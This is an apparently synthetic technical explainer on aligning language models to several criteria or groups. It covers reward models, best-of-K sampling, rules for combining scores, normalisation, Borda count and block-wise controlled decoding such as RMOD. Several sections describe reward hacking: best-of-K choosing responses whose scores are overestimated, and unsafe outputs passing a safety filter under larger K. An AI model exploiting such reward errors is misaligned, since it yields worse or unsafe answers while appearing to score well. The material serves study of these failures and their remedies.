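# Aligning Language Models to Several Criteria or Groups Without Sampling Many Responses

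## Reward models, criteria, groups and best-of-K sampling

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the text so far. Alignment shifts those probabilities so that the model's responses suit its users. Several qualities usually matter at once. For example, a refusal is harmless but unhelpful, while a full answer to a medical question may be helpful but long and not entirely safe. People also weigh these qualities differently, so a response that suits one user may not suit another.

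The most direct way to improve responses on several qualities is to leave the language model unchanged, train a separate scoring model for each quality, sample many responses to every prompt and return the one with the best scores. This works with almost any language model, but it multiplies the computation needed for each answer by the number of samples. Researchers have since developed methods that need less computation, but these use the same kind of scoring models and involve the same trade-off between achieving a high score and preserving the model's original behaviour.

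### Learning a score from comparisons

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, the score. Its training data are usually comparisons: annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that people often find this much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. The standard link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If responses a and b have scores r(a) and r(b), the probability that an annotator picks a is

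P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as likely as possible. In practice, the developer replaces the final layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number, then trains the whole network on the comparisons.

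The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, and the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. The formula also has a single r for everybody, which assumes that all annotators share the same preferences. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences between annotators can bias the scores and produce a model that fits its intended population badly.

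### Raising the reward without leaving the reference model

A reward model is only an estimate, and it is least reliable on responses unlike those in its training data. A developer who simply maximised the score would push the language model towards exactly such responses. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model before alignment:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(q ‖ p)

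Here p is the reference model, q is the aligned model and β is a positive number that sets the size of the penalty for moving away from p. The KL divergence is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over responses y drawn from q. It is zero when the two models are identical. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that a small divergence is desirable because it implies that the aligned model largely keeps the reference model's capabilities.

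The objective has an exact solution. For a prompt x, the best aligned model gives a response y the probability

q(y | x) = p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The solution keeps every response that the reference model could have given, and multiplies its probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. With β = 1, a response that scores two points above another gains on it by a factor of about 7.4. Several criteria fit into the same formula if the developer replaces r with a weighted sum of scores, one per criterion. The list of weights is the weight vector.

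Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute for a real language model. Practical methods therefore approximate the solution, either by changing the model's parameters or by selecting among responses the reference model generates.

### Criteria, groups and individuals

A criterion is a quality of a response, such as harmlessness. A group is a set of people who share some attribute or preference. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany rate responses on five dimensions, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Those dimensions are criteria, and the participants' demographic categories are groups. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, so a single toxicity score depends on which group's ratings went into it.

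Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, cite earlier findings that demographic information does not necessarily predict the right alignment for an individual, and add that the weights on different criteria are often unknown in practice. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, argue that predicting one user's preferences accurately does not show that a system represents the disagreement in a population, and that a good fit to the population can hide errors about groups within it. In their hypothetical example, two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A model that swaps these probabilities still reproduces the overall 50–50 split, but is off by 0.6 for each group.

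What a model should do with disagreement is a further matter. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, defined three aims, which Wu and Bodhwani illustrate with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets:

- Overton pluralism means covering all the reasonable views: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep current access.
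- Steerable pluralism means following a stated perspective faithfully, for instance one that puts access for people with limited mobility first.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a particular population does. If half the residents favour broad expansion, so should half the model's answers.

A method that accepts a weight vector offers a kind of steerability, conditioned on qualities instead of a perspective or a group of people. A method that returns one compromise response to everyone has a different goal from all three. Wu and Bodhwani write that improving the outcome for the worst-served group can be valuable, but caution against assuming that it preserves the full distribution of disagreement.

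### Best-of-K and its worst-case version

In best-of-K, which many papers call best-of-N, the reference model independently generates K complete responses to a prompt. The reward model scores each response, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The method requires no further training of the language model, can generate the K responses in parallel, and lets a developer swap the reward model at any time.

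With several criteria, finding the response with the highest overall score requires weights to combine the scores. *Group Robust Best-of-K Decoding of Language Models for Pluralistic Alignment* (Yoon, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version of best-of-K sampling that doesn't need weights. It scores each of the K responses on every criterion and returns the response whose lowest score is highest. The aim is to avoid neglecting a criterion when its importance to the user is unknown. "Group" in the title refers to a group of reward models, one per criterion, not a group of people.

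Suppose three responses have helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (0.9, 0.3), (0.6, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8). An equal-weight average picks the first, while the worst-case rule picks the second because its lowest score, 0.5, is the highest of the three. Adding 0.4 to every harmlessness score does not change the preference probabilities under the Bradley–Terry formula. The average still picks the first response, but the worst-case rule now picks it too, because the lowest scores are now 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The worst-case rule therefore needs reward models whose scores share a meaningful scale, which comparisons alone do not provide.

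Yoon and colleagues used best-of-K to demonstrate the properties of their objective, and proposed research that might lead to "more practical algorithms". Son and colleagues, largely the same team, later introduced a method that selects short blocks of text. When a block is as long as the whole response, the method becomes a robust form of best-of-K.

### What a larger K buys

The cost of generation grows in direct proportion to K, and every reward model has to score all K responses. The distance travelled from the reference model grows far more slowly. Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between best-of-K and the reference model is at most

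log K − (K − 1)/K

with natural logarithms. For K = 16 this gives 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835, and for K = 256 it gives 5.545 − 0.996 = 4.549. Sixteen times the computation raises the ceiling by about 2.7. A ceiling of 10 would take roughly 60,000 samples per answer.

Earlier papers treated the expression as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues refuted this with a model that has only two responses, each with probability 1/2. Best-of-K can at most make the better response certain, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large K is. The expression is nearly exact when each response is so improbable that K samples almost never contain a repeat.

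Best-of-K performs well for a given divergence from the reference model, and a small divergence is not a fault in itself. Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-K had a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than reinforcement learning did. The win rate is how often a method's response beats an ordinary sample from the reference model. They also show that best-of-K's win rate cannot exceed K/(K + 1), which is 94.1% for K = 16 and 99.6% for K = 256, so most of the available gain on this measure comes at small K.

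The harder limit is that best-of-K can multiply the probability of any response by at most K, which follows from their formula for the distribution of the winning response. If the reference model gives a particular response once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-16 will return it at most 16 times in 10,000. This limit matters more with more criteria, because responses that do well on every criterion are usually rarer than responses that do well on one, and never more common.

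### When a higher score stops meaning a better response

A larger K can also make the answers worse. Best-of-K selects the response with the highest estimated reward, and a larger sample is more likely to include a response whose reward is greatly overestimated. Researchers call this problem reward hacking or over-optimisation. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bounded the resulting loss with a sum of two terms. The first shrinks roughly as 1/K, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second is the square root of K times the reward model's typical error, so it is four times as large at K = 256 as at K = 16. In their experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-K first rose with K and then fell, while the estimated rewards of the chosen answers remained high.

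Their remedy, inference-time pessimism, applies a stronger penalty to responses that are improbable under the reference model. They prove a performance guarantee that holds however many samples the method draws, so drawing more doesn't cause the damage of over-optimisation. But the method still has to draw many samples, and its best guarantee takes slightly more than best-of-K needs for its own, weaker one. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue for judging methods by win rate instead of expected true reward, because win rate is closer to how developers train and evaluate reward models. They prove that earlier approaches are suboptimal by that measure. In their analysis, too, plain best-of-K is open to reward hacking, and they offer a variant that provably eliminates it.

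How often this happens in practice depends on the top of the reward model's range. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Whether or Where?* that at K = 64 about half of all winners come from the top 1% of scores, a region that barely affects a reward model's average accuracy. How good these winners are depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. If the errors are independent of true quality and normally distributed, quality keeps improving with K, but if very large errors are common enough, quality eventually falls back to that of a random response.

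Gui and colleagues then tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses were better than average. The six exceptions all came from one code-generation benchmark, and some were severe. With InternLM2-7B as the reward model, the share of correct programs fell by 17 percentage points between K = 1 and K = 32. Over-optimisation at moderate K therefore looks like a fault of particular reward models, but the test did not cover larger samples or criteria such as harmlessness, which no program can check.

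*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports a case in which the score climbs steadily with K while accuracy peaks and then drops, so choosing K requires an independent measure of quality. A second criterion can add a second source of error. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) examines systems that discard responses failing a safety filter and then return the highest-reward response among the rest. The filter mistakenly passes some unsafe responses, and if those score well on reward, a larger K returns them more often.

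### Three families of alternatives

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) divides pluralistic methods into those that build preferences into a model's parameters during training and those that steer its output during use. Adding a third family, methods that learn how to combine the reward models, helps classify the alternatives to best-of-K.

Search during generation keeps the reference model fixed but chooses among short blocks or single tokens, so a poor start does not waste a whole response. Beirami and colleagues state that block-by-block selection generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence with a K about ten times smaller than selection among whole responses. The operator must still run the search for every answer, and must first train a model that can judge unfinished text. The weights on the criteria or groups can be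 set when the user's request arrives, and under the worst-case rule nobody has to supply them.

When the weights on the criteria are unknown, learned combination estimates them from preference data, or estimates what each person would prefer. Most of the effort goes into collecting the data and fitting the estimates, and the method requires judgements from the people in question. This gives a better score, but producing a response from it still requires search or training.

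With fine-tuning, most of the computation happens before deployment, and each answer then takes about as much computation as one ordinary response. But the developer must either choose the trade-off between criteria in advance or train the model on a range of weight vectors from which users can choose later.

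## Rules for combining several scores into one choice

Every method that serves several criteria needs a rule for combining their scores. Best-of-K applies the rule to complete responses, while the alternatives apply it to blocks of text, single tokens or training rewards. Two systems with the same reward models and candidate responses can return different answers if their rules differ.

### Weighted sum, worst case and product

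Each rule combines a response's scores into one number, and the system returns the response with the highest number. The weighted sum multiplies each score by the weight of its criterion and adds the results. The worst-case rule takes the lowest score. The product rule multiplies the scores together. Economists call this product Nash welfare when the scores are different people's utilities.

Suppose that three responses have these scores:

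| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Brevity | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 7 | 18 | 2 | 126 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16 | 5 | 150 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 5 | 17 | 4 | 160 |

With equal weights, the sum picks A, the worst-case rule picks B and the product picks C. Other weights can change the sum's choice. For example, weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 give totals of 5.3 for A, 5.4 for B and 5.7 for C, so the sum picks C.

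In an equal-weight sum, a point counts the same whichever score it is added to, so A's helpfulness and brevity make up for its poor harmlessness. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out that a sum gives the same total whether everyone has a welfare of 0.5 or half the people have 1 and the other half 0. With a product, a one-point gain matters more when the score is low. Raising a 2 to a 3 increases the product by 50%, while raising a 9 to a 10 increases it by 11%. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) cites a 1979 result by Kaneko and Nakamura that Nash welfare is the only function satisfying four axioms, including Pareto optimality and anonymity (it doesn't matter which person has which utility). Those axioms concern people, but *Welfarist Formulations for Diverse Similarity Search* (2026) applies the same formula to attributes of search results, treating each attribute as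 a person.

If any score is zero, the product is zero. *GTAlign* (2025) uses this property deliberately. Its training reward is the square root of the product of the user's welfare and the model's, so the reward is zero if either is zero. But *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) notes that the product makes sense only for positive numbers, and raw reward-model scores are often negative.

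Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace each raw score with the probability that an annotator would prefer the response to a fixed reference response. They then add the logarithms of these probabilities, which ranks responses in the same order as multiplying the probabilities. In their example, one response beats the reference with probability 0.9 on each of two criteria, and another does so with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. The raw scores, measured from the reference, add up to about 4.4 for both responses, but the products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45. If the two judgements are independent for any given response, the product is the probability that the response is good on both criteria. Wang and colleagues used a stock refusal as the reference for harmlessness and, for helpfulness, a score that about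 15% of the model's own samples exceed. Training on the transformed scores gave better results than training on the raw sum at every strength of the KL penalty they tried.

### Penalising disagreement between raters

People may also disagree about a single response, and an average hides this. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, rank responses by what they call the entropic value of their ratings:

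V = −(1/β) × log(average of exp(−β × rating))

The positive number β sets the degree of caution. When β is close to zero, V is close to the ordinary average, and as β grows, V approaches the lowest rating. Suppose the three numbers for each response in the table were ratings from three people. With β = 0.1, A wins with 5.55, just ahead of C with 5.53. With β = 0.2, C wins with 5.40, against 5.31 for B and 5.10 for A. With β = 1, B wins with 5.24, and A falls to 3.09. So changing β alone reproduces all three choices in the table.

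The difference between the average and V is the risk premium. DARC can exclude responses whose risk premium exceeds a cap, or subtract a multiple of the premium from V. A simpler version scores each response by its mean rating minus λ times the standard deviation of its ratings. With λ = 1, the scores are 2.4 for A, 3.6 for C and 4.8 for B. Another version shortlists every response whose V is within ε of the best, then returns the one with the smallest standard deviation. With β = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, it shortlists C and B and returns B.

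Unlike V alone, a score that subtracts a penalty for spread can fall when one of the ratings rises. Ratings of 5, 5 and 5 have a mean minus standard deviation of 5, while ratings of 5, 5 and 9 have only 4.0, although nobody likes the second response less.

On MT-Bench, a standard set of test conversations, the shortlist version received a mean human rating of 8.08, compared with 7.56 for ordinary best-of-K. The gain was 1.04 points on the fifth of prompts where people disagreed most and 0.13 on the fifth where they disagreed least. Few deployed systems have several human ratings for every candidate, so Zou and colleagues also tested a substitute. They reworded each response several times and measured how much the reward model's score changed. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, or 0.41 after controlling for average reward and length. It is useful for finding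 contentious prompts, but it contains no information about who disagrees, so it cannot show whether the same group loses every time.

DARC can also apply the formula for V across several reward models, which gives a softened version of the worst-case rule. It first normalises each model's scores, because different models use different scales.

### Why scores have no common scale

Multiplying every harmlessness score in the table by ten changes the choice under two of the rules, even though the responses are the same. The sums become 36 for A, 61 for B and 53 for C, so the equal-weight sum switches from A to B. The lowest scores become 7, 5 and 5, so the worst-case rule switches from B to A. The product rule still selects C, because all three products grow tenfold. But adding 4 points to every original harmlessness score instead makes the products 378, 270 and 320, so the product rule switches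 from C to A.

Reward models do not determine how to shift or scale their scores before combining them. The zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary. In the ideal case, the gap between two responses' scores determines how likely an annotator is to prefer the higher-scoring one, so it measures how consistently annotators choose, not how much the difference matters to them. A trivial flaw that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than a serious one that annotators find hard to judge.

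The units also depend on how the developer trained the reward model. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) calls the scale of reward-model scores arbitrary and warns against comparing score margins across models. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that score ranges differed strikingly between the reward models it examined.

The effect of a weight therefore depends on how much the candidates' scores vary on that criterion. Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) prove that a criterion's influence on a weighted sum is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its scores across the candidates. A criterion on which all candidates score the same has no influence, whatever its weight. In *Swiss-Knife*, their step-by-step search system, the typical standard deviations for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty were in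 the ratio 6.4 : 4.5 : 1. With equal weights, honesty would have had less than a tenth of the total influence instead of a third.

### What normalising within a batch repairs

The usual remedy is to normalise each criterion's scores across the candidate responses to a prompt by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Karmakar and colleagues prove that shifting or positively rescaling the original reward models does not change how a weighted sum of these normalised scores ranks the candidates, and that each criterion's influence then equals its weight. In the running example, the normalised sums are 1.15 for A, −0.97 for B and −0.17 for C, with or without the tenfold change in harmlessness.

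Removing normalisation from the system lowered a combined measure of quality, safety and honesty from 0.74 to 0.52. Honesty fell most and safety hardly changed, as expected from the measured spreads. However, the experiment removed normalisation from every part of the system at once, so the result does not isolate its effect on the balance between criteria. Even with normalisation, the requested weights correlated only weakly with the qualities obtained (0.21, not statistically significant).

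Normalised scores also depend on which candidates are in the batch. Add a fourth response, D, with scores of 1, 4 and 0. D is no better than C on any criterion, so adding it should not change the winner. But it greatly widens the spread of the helpfulness and brevity scores, which shrinks A's normalised lead on both. The normalised sums become 0.43 for A, 1.44 for B and 1.17 for C, and the winner changes from A to B.

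Normalising changes the meaning of the worst-case rule. The lowest normalised scores of A, B and C in the original batch are −1.34, −1.34 and −0.71, so the rule now picks C instead of B. It selects the response that falls least far behind its rivals, rather than the one with the highest minimum quality. If every candidate is dangerous, the least dangerous still gets a good normalised score for harmlessness.

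Normalising can also make small differences too important. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that normalising within each prompt gives more weight to a reward that hardly varies between responses to that prompt. Normalising also doesn't prevent the same quality from being counted twice when two criteria are similar. In the paper's experiments with four rewards for training a model to use software tools, the overlap between rewards accounted for 57% of the variance of the weighted sum.

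Whitening converts correlated rewards into uncorrelated components before applying the weights. This can reverse the effect of a criterion. For example, with two rewards weighted 1 and 0.3, the second gets a negative effective weight once their correlation exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics experiment with two nearly identical rewards, the one with the smaller weight, which scored correct formatting, fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training.

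The credit a response gets also depends on whether the trainer normalises the rewards before or after adding them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, consider a pair of responses in which one meets neither of two requirements. If the trainer adds the rewards first, the other response gets 0.71 whether it meets one requirement or both. If the trainer normalises each reward first, it gets 0.71 for meeting one and 1.41 for meeting both. They also found that a model often optimises for the easier reward regardless of the weights, so they count that reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold. If brevity counted only for responses with a harmlessness score of at least 4, A would have 11 points, B 16 and C 17, so C would win.

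### Worst case on average and worst case in each response

A weighted sum can't pick some reasonable compromises, whatever the weights. Suppose that three responses score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two criteria. If the first criterion has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, their sums are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Either 10w or 10(1 − w) is always at least 5, so (4, 4) never wins. On a graph, (4, 4) lies below the straight line between the other two points, and a weighted sum never picks a point below such a line. *gTLO* (2022) describes the same limitation in reinforcement learning, and Karmakar and colleagues confirm that normalising does not remove it. The worst-case rule picks (4, 4), because its lowest score is 4 and the lowest score of each other response is 0.

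Now suppose the system tosses a coin to choose between the two extremes. Its average scores are (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both criteria. If the worst-case rule applies to these averages, the coin toss wins, 5 to 4. If the rule applies to each response before averaging, the coin toss scores 0, because every response it produces scores 0 on one criterion.

*AETDICE* (2026) explains that under a nonlinear rule, such as the worst-case rule, averaging scores before combining them gives a different result from combining them first. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) recommends averaging first when a user benefits from many runs of a system, and combining first when the user depends on a single run. For example, a good average doesn't help someone who asks one urgent medical question and gets an answer that is either useless or dangerous. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes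 a third option, applying the rule at each step, which suits cases where a dangerous combination at any one moment matters in itself.

If the two scores measure how satisfied two groups are, and the same question comes up often, alternating between answers may be fair. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair, since any one answer leaves out relevant considerations.

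Published methods differ in whether they average scores before combining them. The worst-case version of best-of-K takes the lowest score of each response, while the objective of Son and colleagues uses the average value of each criterion over the blocks of text a model might generate next. A reported worst-case reward is ambiguous unless the paper states whether the minimum was taken before or after averaging over prompts. Averaging first can make a system look balanced even if it neglects harmlessness on half the prompts and helpfulness on the other half.

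### The argument for the worst-case rule

Son and colleagues defend the worst-case rule for cases in which nobody knows how much each criterion matters. The argument can be set out in three premises:

1. A group's satisfaction with a response is a weighted average of its scores on the criteria.
2. The developer does not know the groups' weights.
3. The developer should protect the worst-off group.

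A group's satisfaction with a response is a weighted average of the response's scores, so it cannot be lower than the lowest score. It equals the lowest score when the group cares only about that criterion. The lowest score is therefore the least satisfaction that any possible group can get from the response, and the worst-case rule chooses the response for which this minimum is highest. In the example, every possible group gets at least 5 from B, but some could get as little as 2 from A.

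The first premise requires that no group value a criterion negatively. Suppose a group wants long answers, so that its satisfaction is helpfulness minus brevity. It gets 2 from A, 3 from C and only 1 from B, far below the promised 5. A developer can add a criterion for detail, scored as 10 minus brevity. But the lower of the brevity and detail scores can never exceed 5, so the rule favours medium-length answers whether or not anyone wants them.

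In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) also assume that satisfaction is linear in a set of features, but they allow negative weights. They note that richer features can represent more complicated preferences, such as a minimum requirement. This makes the linear assumption easier to defend, but the guarantee still needs non-negative weights.

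The second premise is often too strong. A developer may not know the exact weights, yet still be confident that nobody cares only about brevity. Allowing for such a group makes the rule so pessimistic that it ranks scores of (5, 5, 5) above (4.9, 10, 10). Because the rule depends only on the lowest score, one inaccurate reward model can also decide the outcome. Using partial knowledge to narrow the range of weights reduces the pessimism and can change the choice. If every group gives each criterion a weight of at least 0.2, the lowest possible satisfaction is 4.4 for A, 5.2 for B and 5.0 for C, so B still wins. With a minimum weight of 0.3, these become 5.6, 5.3 and 5.5, and A wins. Softer versions of the rule, such as DARC's, also reduce the pessimism, but somebody has to choose how cautious to be.

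The third premise is a moral claim, and economists have a well-known argument against it. As Wojtowicz and colleagues explain, Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if society's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, and society is indifferent whenever everyone in it is, then those preferences must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. A minimum is not a weighted sum. A defender can reply that fairness is a reason to reject those axioms for a whole society, even if they suit one person. Another objection is that the rule ignores how many people gain or lose, so it will impose a large loss on 99% of users to secure a small gain for the remaining 1%, who may be hypothetical. As a compromise, Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximising total welfare subject to a limit on the harm to any person or group. Protecting the worst-off is a special case of this. In the running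 example, requiring every score to be at least 4 excludes A, and C is then chosen over B because its sum is higher.

All three premises also assume that the scores share a common scale. Considering every possible weight vector doesn't remove this dependence, since multiplying the harmlessness scores by ten moved the worst-case choice from B to A while the people and the responses stayed the same. Wang and colleagues' reference responses partly solve this problem, because a 60% chance of beating a reference has a definite meaning for every criterion. The developer still has to choose references that are equally acceptable on each criterion, which is again a judgement about how much the criteria matter.

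### The rule inside ordinary training

Ordinary reward-model training applies a combining rule even if the developer never chose one, because it pools all annotators' comparisons and fits one score to each response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when annotators differ in ways the model's input doesn't capture, this training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

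Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that reward model training ranks responses by Borda count, which orders them by average win rate. Training adjusts the scores until each response's predicted average win rate equals its observed one. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so responses that win more often get higher scores. The result is exact only if the developer knows the preference probabilities for every pair and can give each response any score. Real reward models learn from a small number of comparisons and generalise to new text, so they only approximate Borda count.

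Suppose three equally large groups judge A, B and C, each by a different one of the three criteria. A beats both B and C in two of the groups, while B and C tie. The Borda scores are 0.67 for A and 0.42 for each of the others, so A wins, even though the group that judges by harmlessness ranks it last. Multiplying the harmlessness scores by ten doesn't change the result, because Borda count uses only how each group ranks the responses. It therefore also ignores how strongly people feel.

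Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If omitting this information gains 80% of users one point each and loses the other 20% ten points each, average welfare falls by 1.2 points, yet omitting it wins 80% of the comparisons.

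The same result applies to criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic contains some comparisons based on helpfulness and others based on harmlessness. When a developer pools them, the reward model receives no information about which criterion an annotator was using, and the proportions of the two kinds act as unstated weights.

Borda count tends to favour responses that many people find acceptable over responses that divide them. Halpern and colleagues report the classic criticism that this rewards blandness. Small changes to the training procedure can produce a different rule. For example, many developers replace a split vote with the majority's choice before training, which leads to the Copeland rule instead. This rule ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority votes each one wins. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and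 Du, 2026) constructs training losses that correspond to other classical voting rules.

The choice of voting rule can change the winner. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three alternatives in which Borda count and two other established rules each pick a different winner from the same ballots. They argue that developers should choose the rule deliberately, using social choice theory, the study of how groups can make decisions. The rule can also give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, because under Borda count doing so sometimes gets them a result they like better.

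## Searching in short blocks instead of whole responses

Best-of-K applies its combining rule once, to complete responses, while block search applies it every few words. Block search generates several short continuations, keeps the best one and extends it. Reward models score complete responses, so block search also needs a value function, a model that scores unfinished text.

### Controlled decoding

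Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, proposed the basic procedure:

1. The reference model generates K alternative continuations, each M tokens long.
2. A value function scores the text so far together with each continuation.
3. The system appends the continuation with the highest score and discards the others.
4. It repeats these steps until the chosen continuation ends the response.

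When M equals the response length, this is best-of-K. With shorter blocks, the system can show the user the first M tokens as soon as it has chosen them, while best-of-K has to finish all K responses before showing anything.

The value of an unfinished response is the average reward it would receive if the reference model wrote the rest. If 70% of the possible completions earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the value is 0.7. Estimating this by sampling completions for every candidate would cost more than best-of-K, so Mudgal and colleagues train a model to predict it. The reference model writes a complete response y to each training prompt x, the reward model scores it, and training minimises

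½ × Σ (V(x, first t tokens of y) − r(x, y))²

where the sum runs over every length t. Each unfinished version of a response therefore has the final reward as its target. A single target may be far from the true value, but the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean. In the example, the targets are all 0 or 1, and the best prediction is 0.7.

A second loss reduces the noise by replacing the final reward as the target for unfinished text. The new target is the value function's own prediction one token later, averaged over the possible next tokens using the reference model's probabilities. Complete responses still have the actual reward as their target. This version can learn from responses that another model wrote, but training requires the reference model's next-token probabilities.

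### Where block search matched best-of-K

Mudgal and colleagues first used response length as the reward because it is easy to measure and leaves no room for reward hacking. With the second loss, block search at K = 6 produced responses about as long as those from best-of-50, at about the same KL divergence from the reference model. The first loss gave much noisier predictions and worse results.

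The ceiling on the divergence helps explain the match. For K = 6, it is 0.96 per block, so three blocks have a combined ceiling of 2.9, the same as for one choice among 50 complete responses.

In the other tests, on helpfulness and harmlessness and on summarising Reddit posts, block search clearly improved on the reference model but did not match best-of-K. This is probably because block search relies on value functions, which were less accurate than the reward model. When Mudgal and colleagues tested both on pairs of complete responses, the reward model's preferences matched those of human annotators 71% of the time, compared with only 63% for the value functions. With a less accurate scorer, block search can lose more through bad choices than it gains by choosing more often.

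Controlled decoding also handles several criteria. Selecting for helpfulness and harmlessness alone made responses longer, so Mudgal and colleagues added a length penalty to each block's score. This kept the length down but reduced helpfulness and harmlessness. Changing the penalty's weight requires no retraining. The value function also worked with a different language model from the one it was trained for, and with that model block search did match best-of-K.

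Later systems changed the scorer and where the search selects a continuation. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) found that fixed-size blocks are sufficient with a process reward model, which scores partial responses. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) trains one such model per criterion and selects among continuations at natural boundaries in the text. Targeting a criterion in the search raised its score and left the other scores close to their original levels.

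### RMOD: worst-case weights for every block

In all of these searches, someone has to choose the criterion or the weights. Son and colleagues presented Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD) at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. RMOD removes that requirement by calculating new weights for every block, giving more weight to criteria on which the response is likely to do badly.

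The calculation starts from a game between two players. One chooses q, a probability distribution over possible next blocks. The other chooses the weight vector w and tries to make the first player's result as bad as possible:

maximise over q, minimise over w: λ × Σ w_g V_g(q) − KL(q ‖ p)

Here p is the reference model, and V_g(q) is the average value of criterion g over blocks drawn from q. The number λ is the reciprocal of β in the standard objective, so a larger λ lets q move further from p. For any q, the second player's best move is to put all the weight on the criterion with the lowest average value. The game therefore applies the worst-case rule, with a KL penalty, to averages.

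Solving it takes three steps. First, the objective is linear in w and concave in q, so the minimax theorem allows the players to move in the opposite order without changing the result. Second, once w is fixed, the first player faces the ordinary alignment problem, with the weighted value S(z) of block z as the reward. The exact solution to that problem gives the best response, q(z) = p(z) × exp(λ S(z)) / Z. Third, substituting this q into the objective cancels everything except log Z. The worst-case weights are those that minimise

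log Z = log(average of exp(λ S(z)) over blocks z drawn from p)

This problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global one, and it has only one unknown per criterion. The value function needs to score each block only once, because its predictions do not depend on the weights. At the solution, all criteria with positive weight have the same average value under q, and criteria with zero weight have an average at least as high.

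The exact solution involves every possible block, so the practical algorithm uses the K sampled blocks instead. It starts with equal weights and repeatedly updates them:

new w_g = w_g × exp(−η × λ × w_g × average of [V_g(z) × exp(λ S(z))])

The step size η controls how far the weights move at each update. A criterion with high values loses weight faster than one with low values, so the weighting shifts towards the neglected criterion. After a fixed number of updates, RMOD keeps the block with the highest weighted value.

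Suppose the value functions give three candidate blocks these values:

| Block | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted value, equal weights | Weighted value, worst-case weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.1 |

Equal weights select block 1, but the exact worst-case weights select block 2. No block has a higher value for harmlessness than for helpfulness, so moving weight to harmlessness never raises a block's weighted value, and it lowers the values of blocks 1 and 3. Putting all the weight on harmlessness therefore minimizes log Z for any λ.

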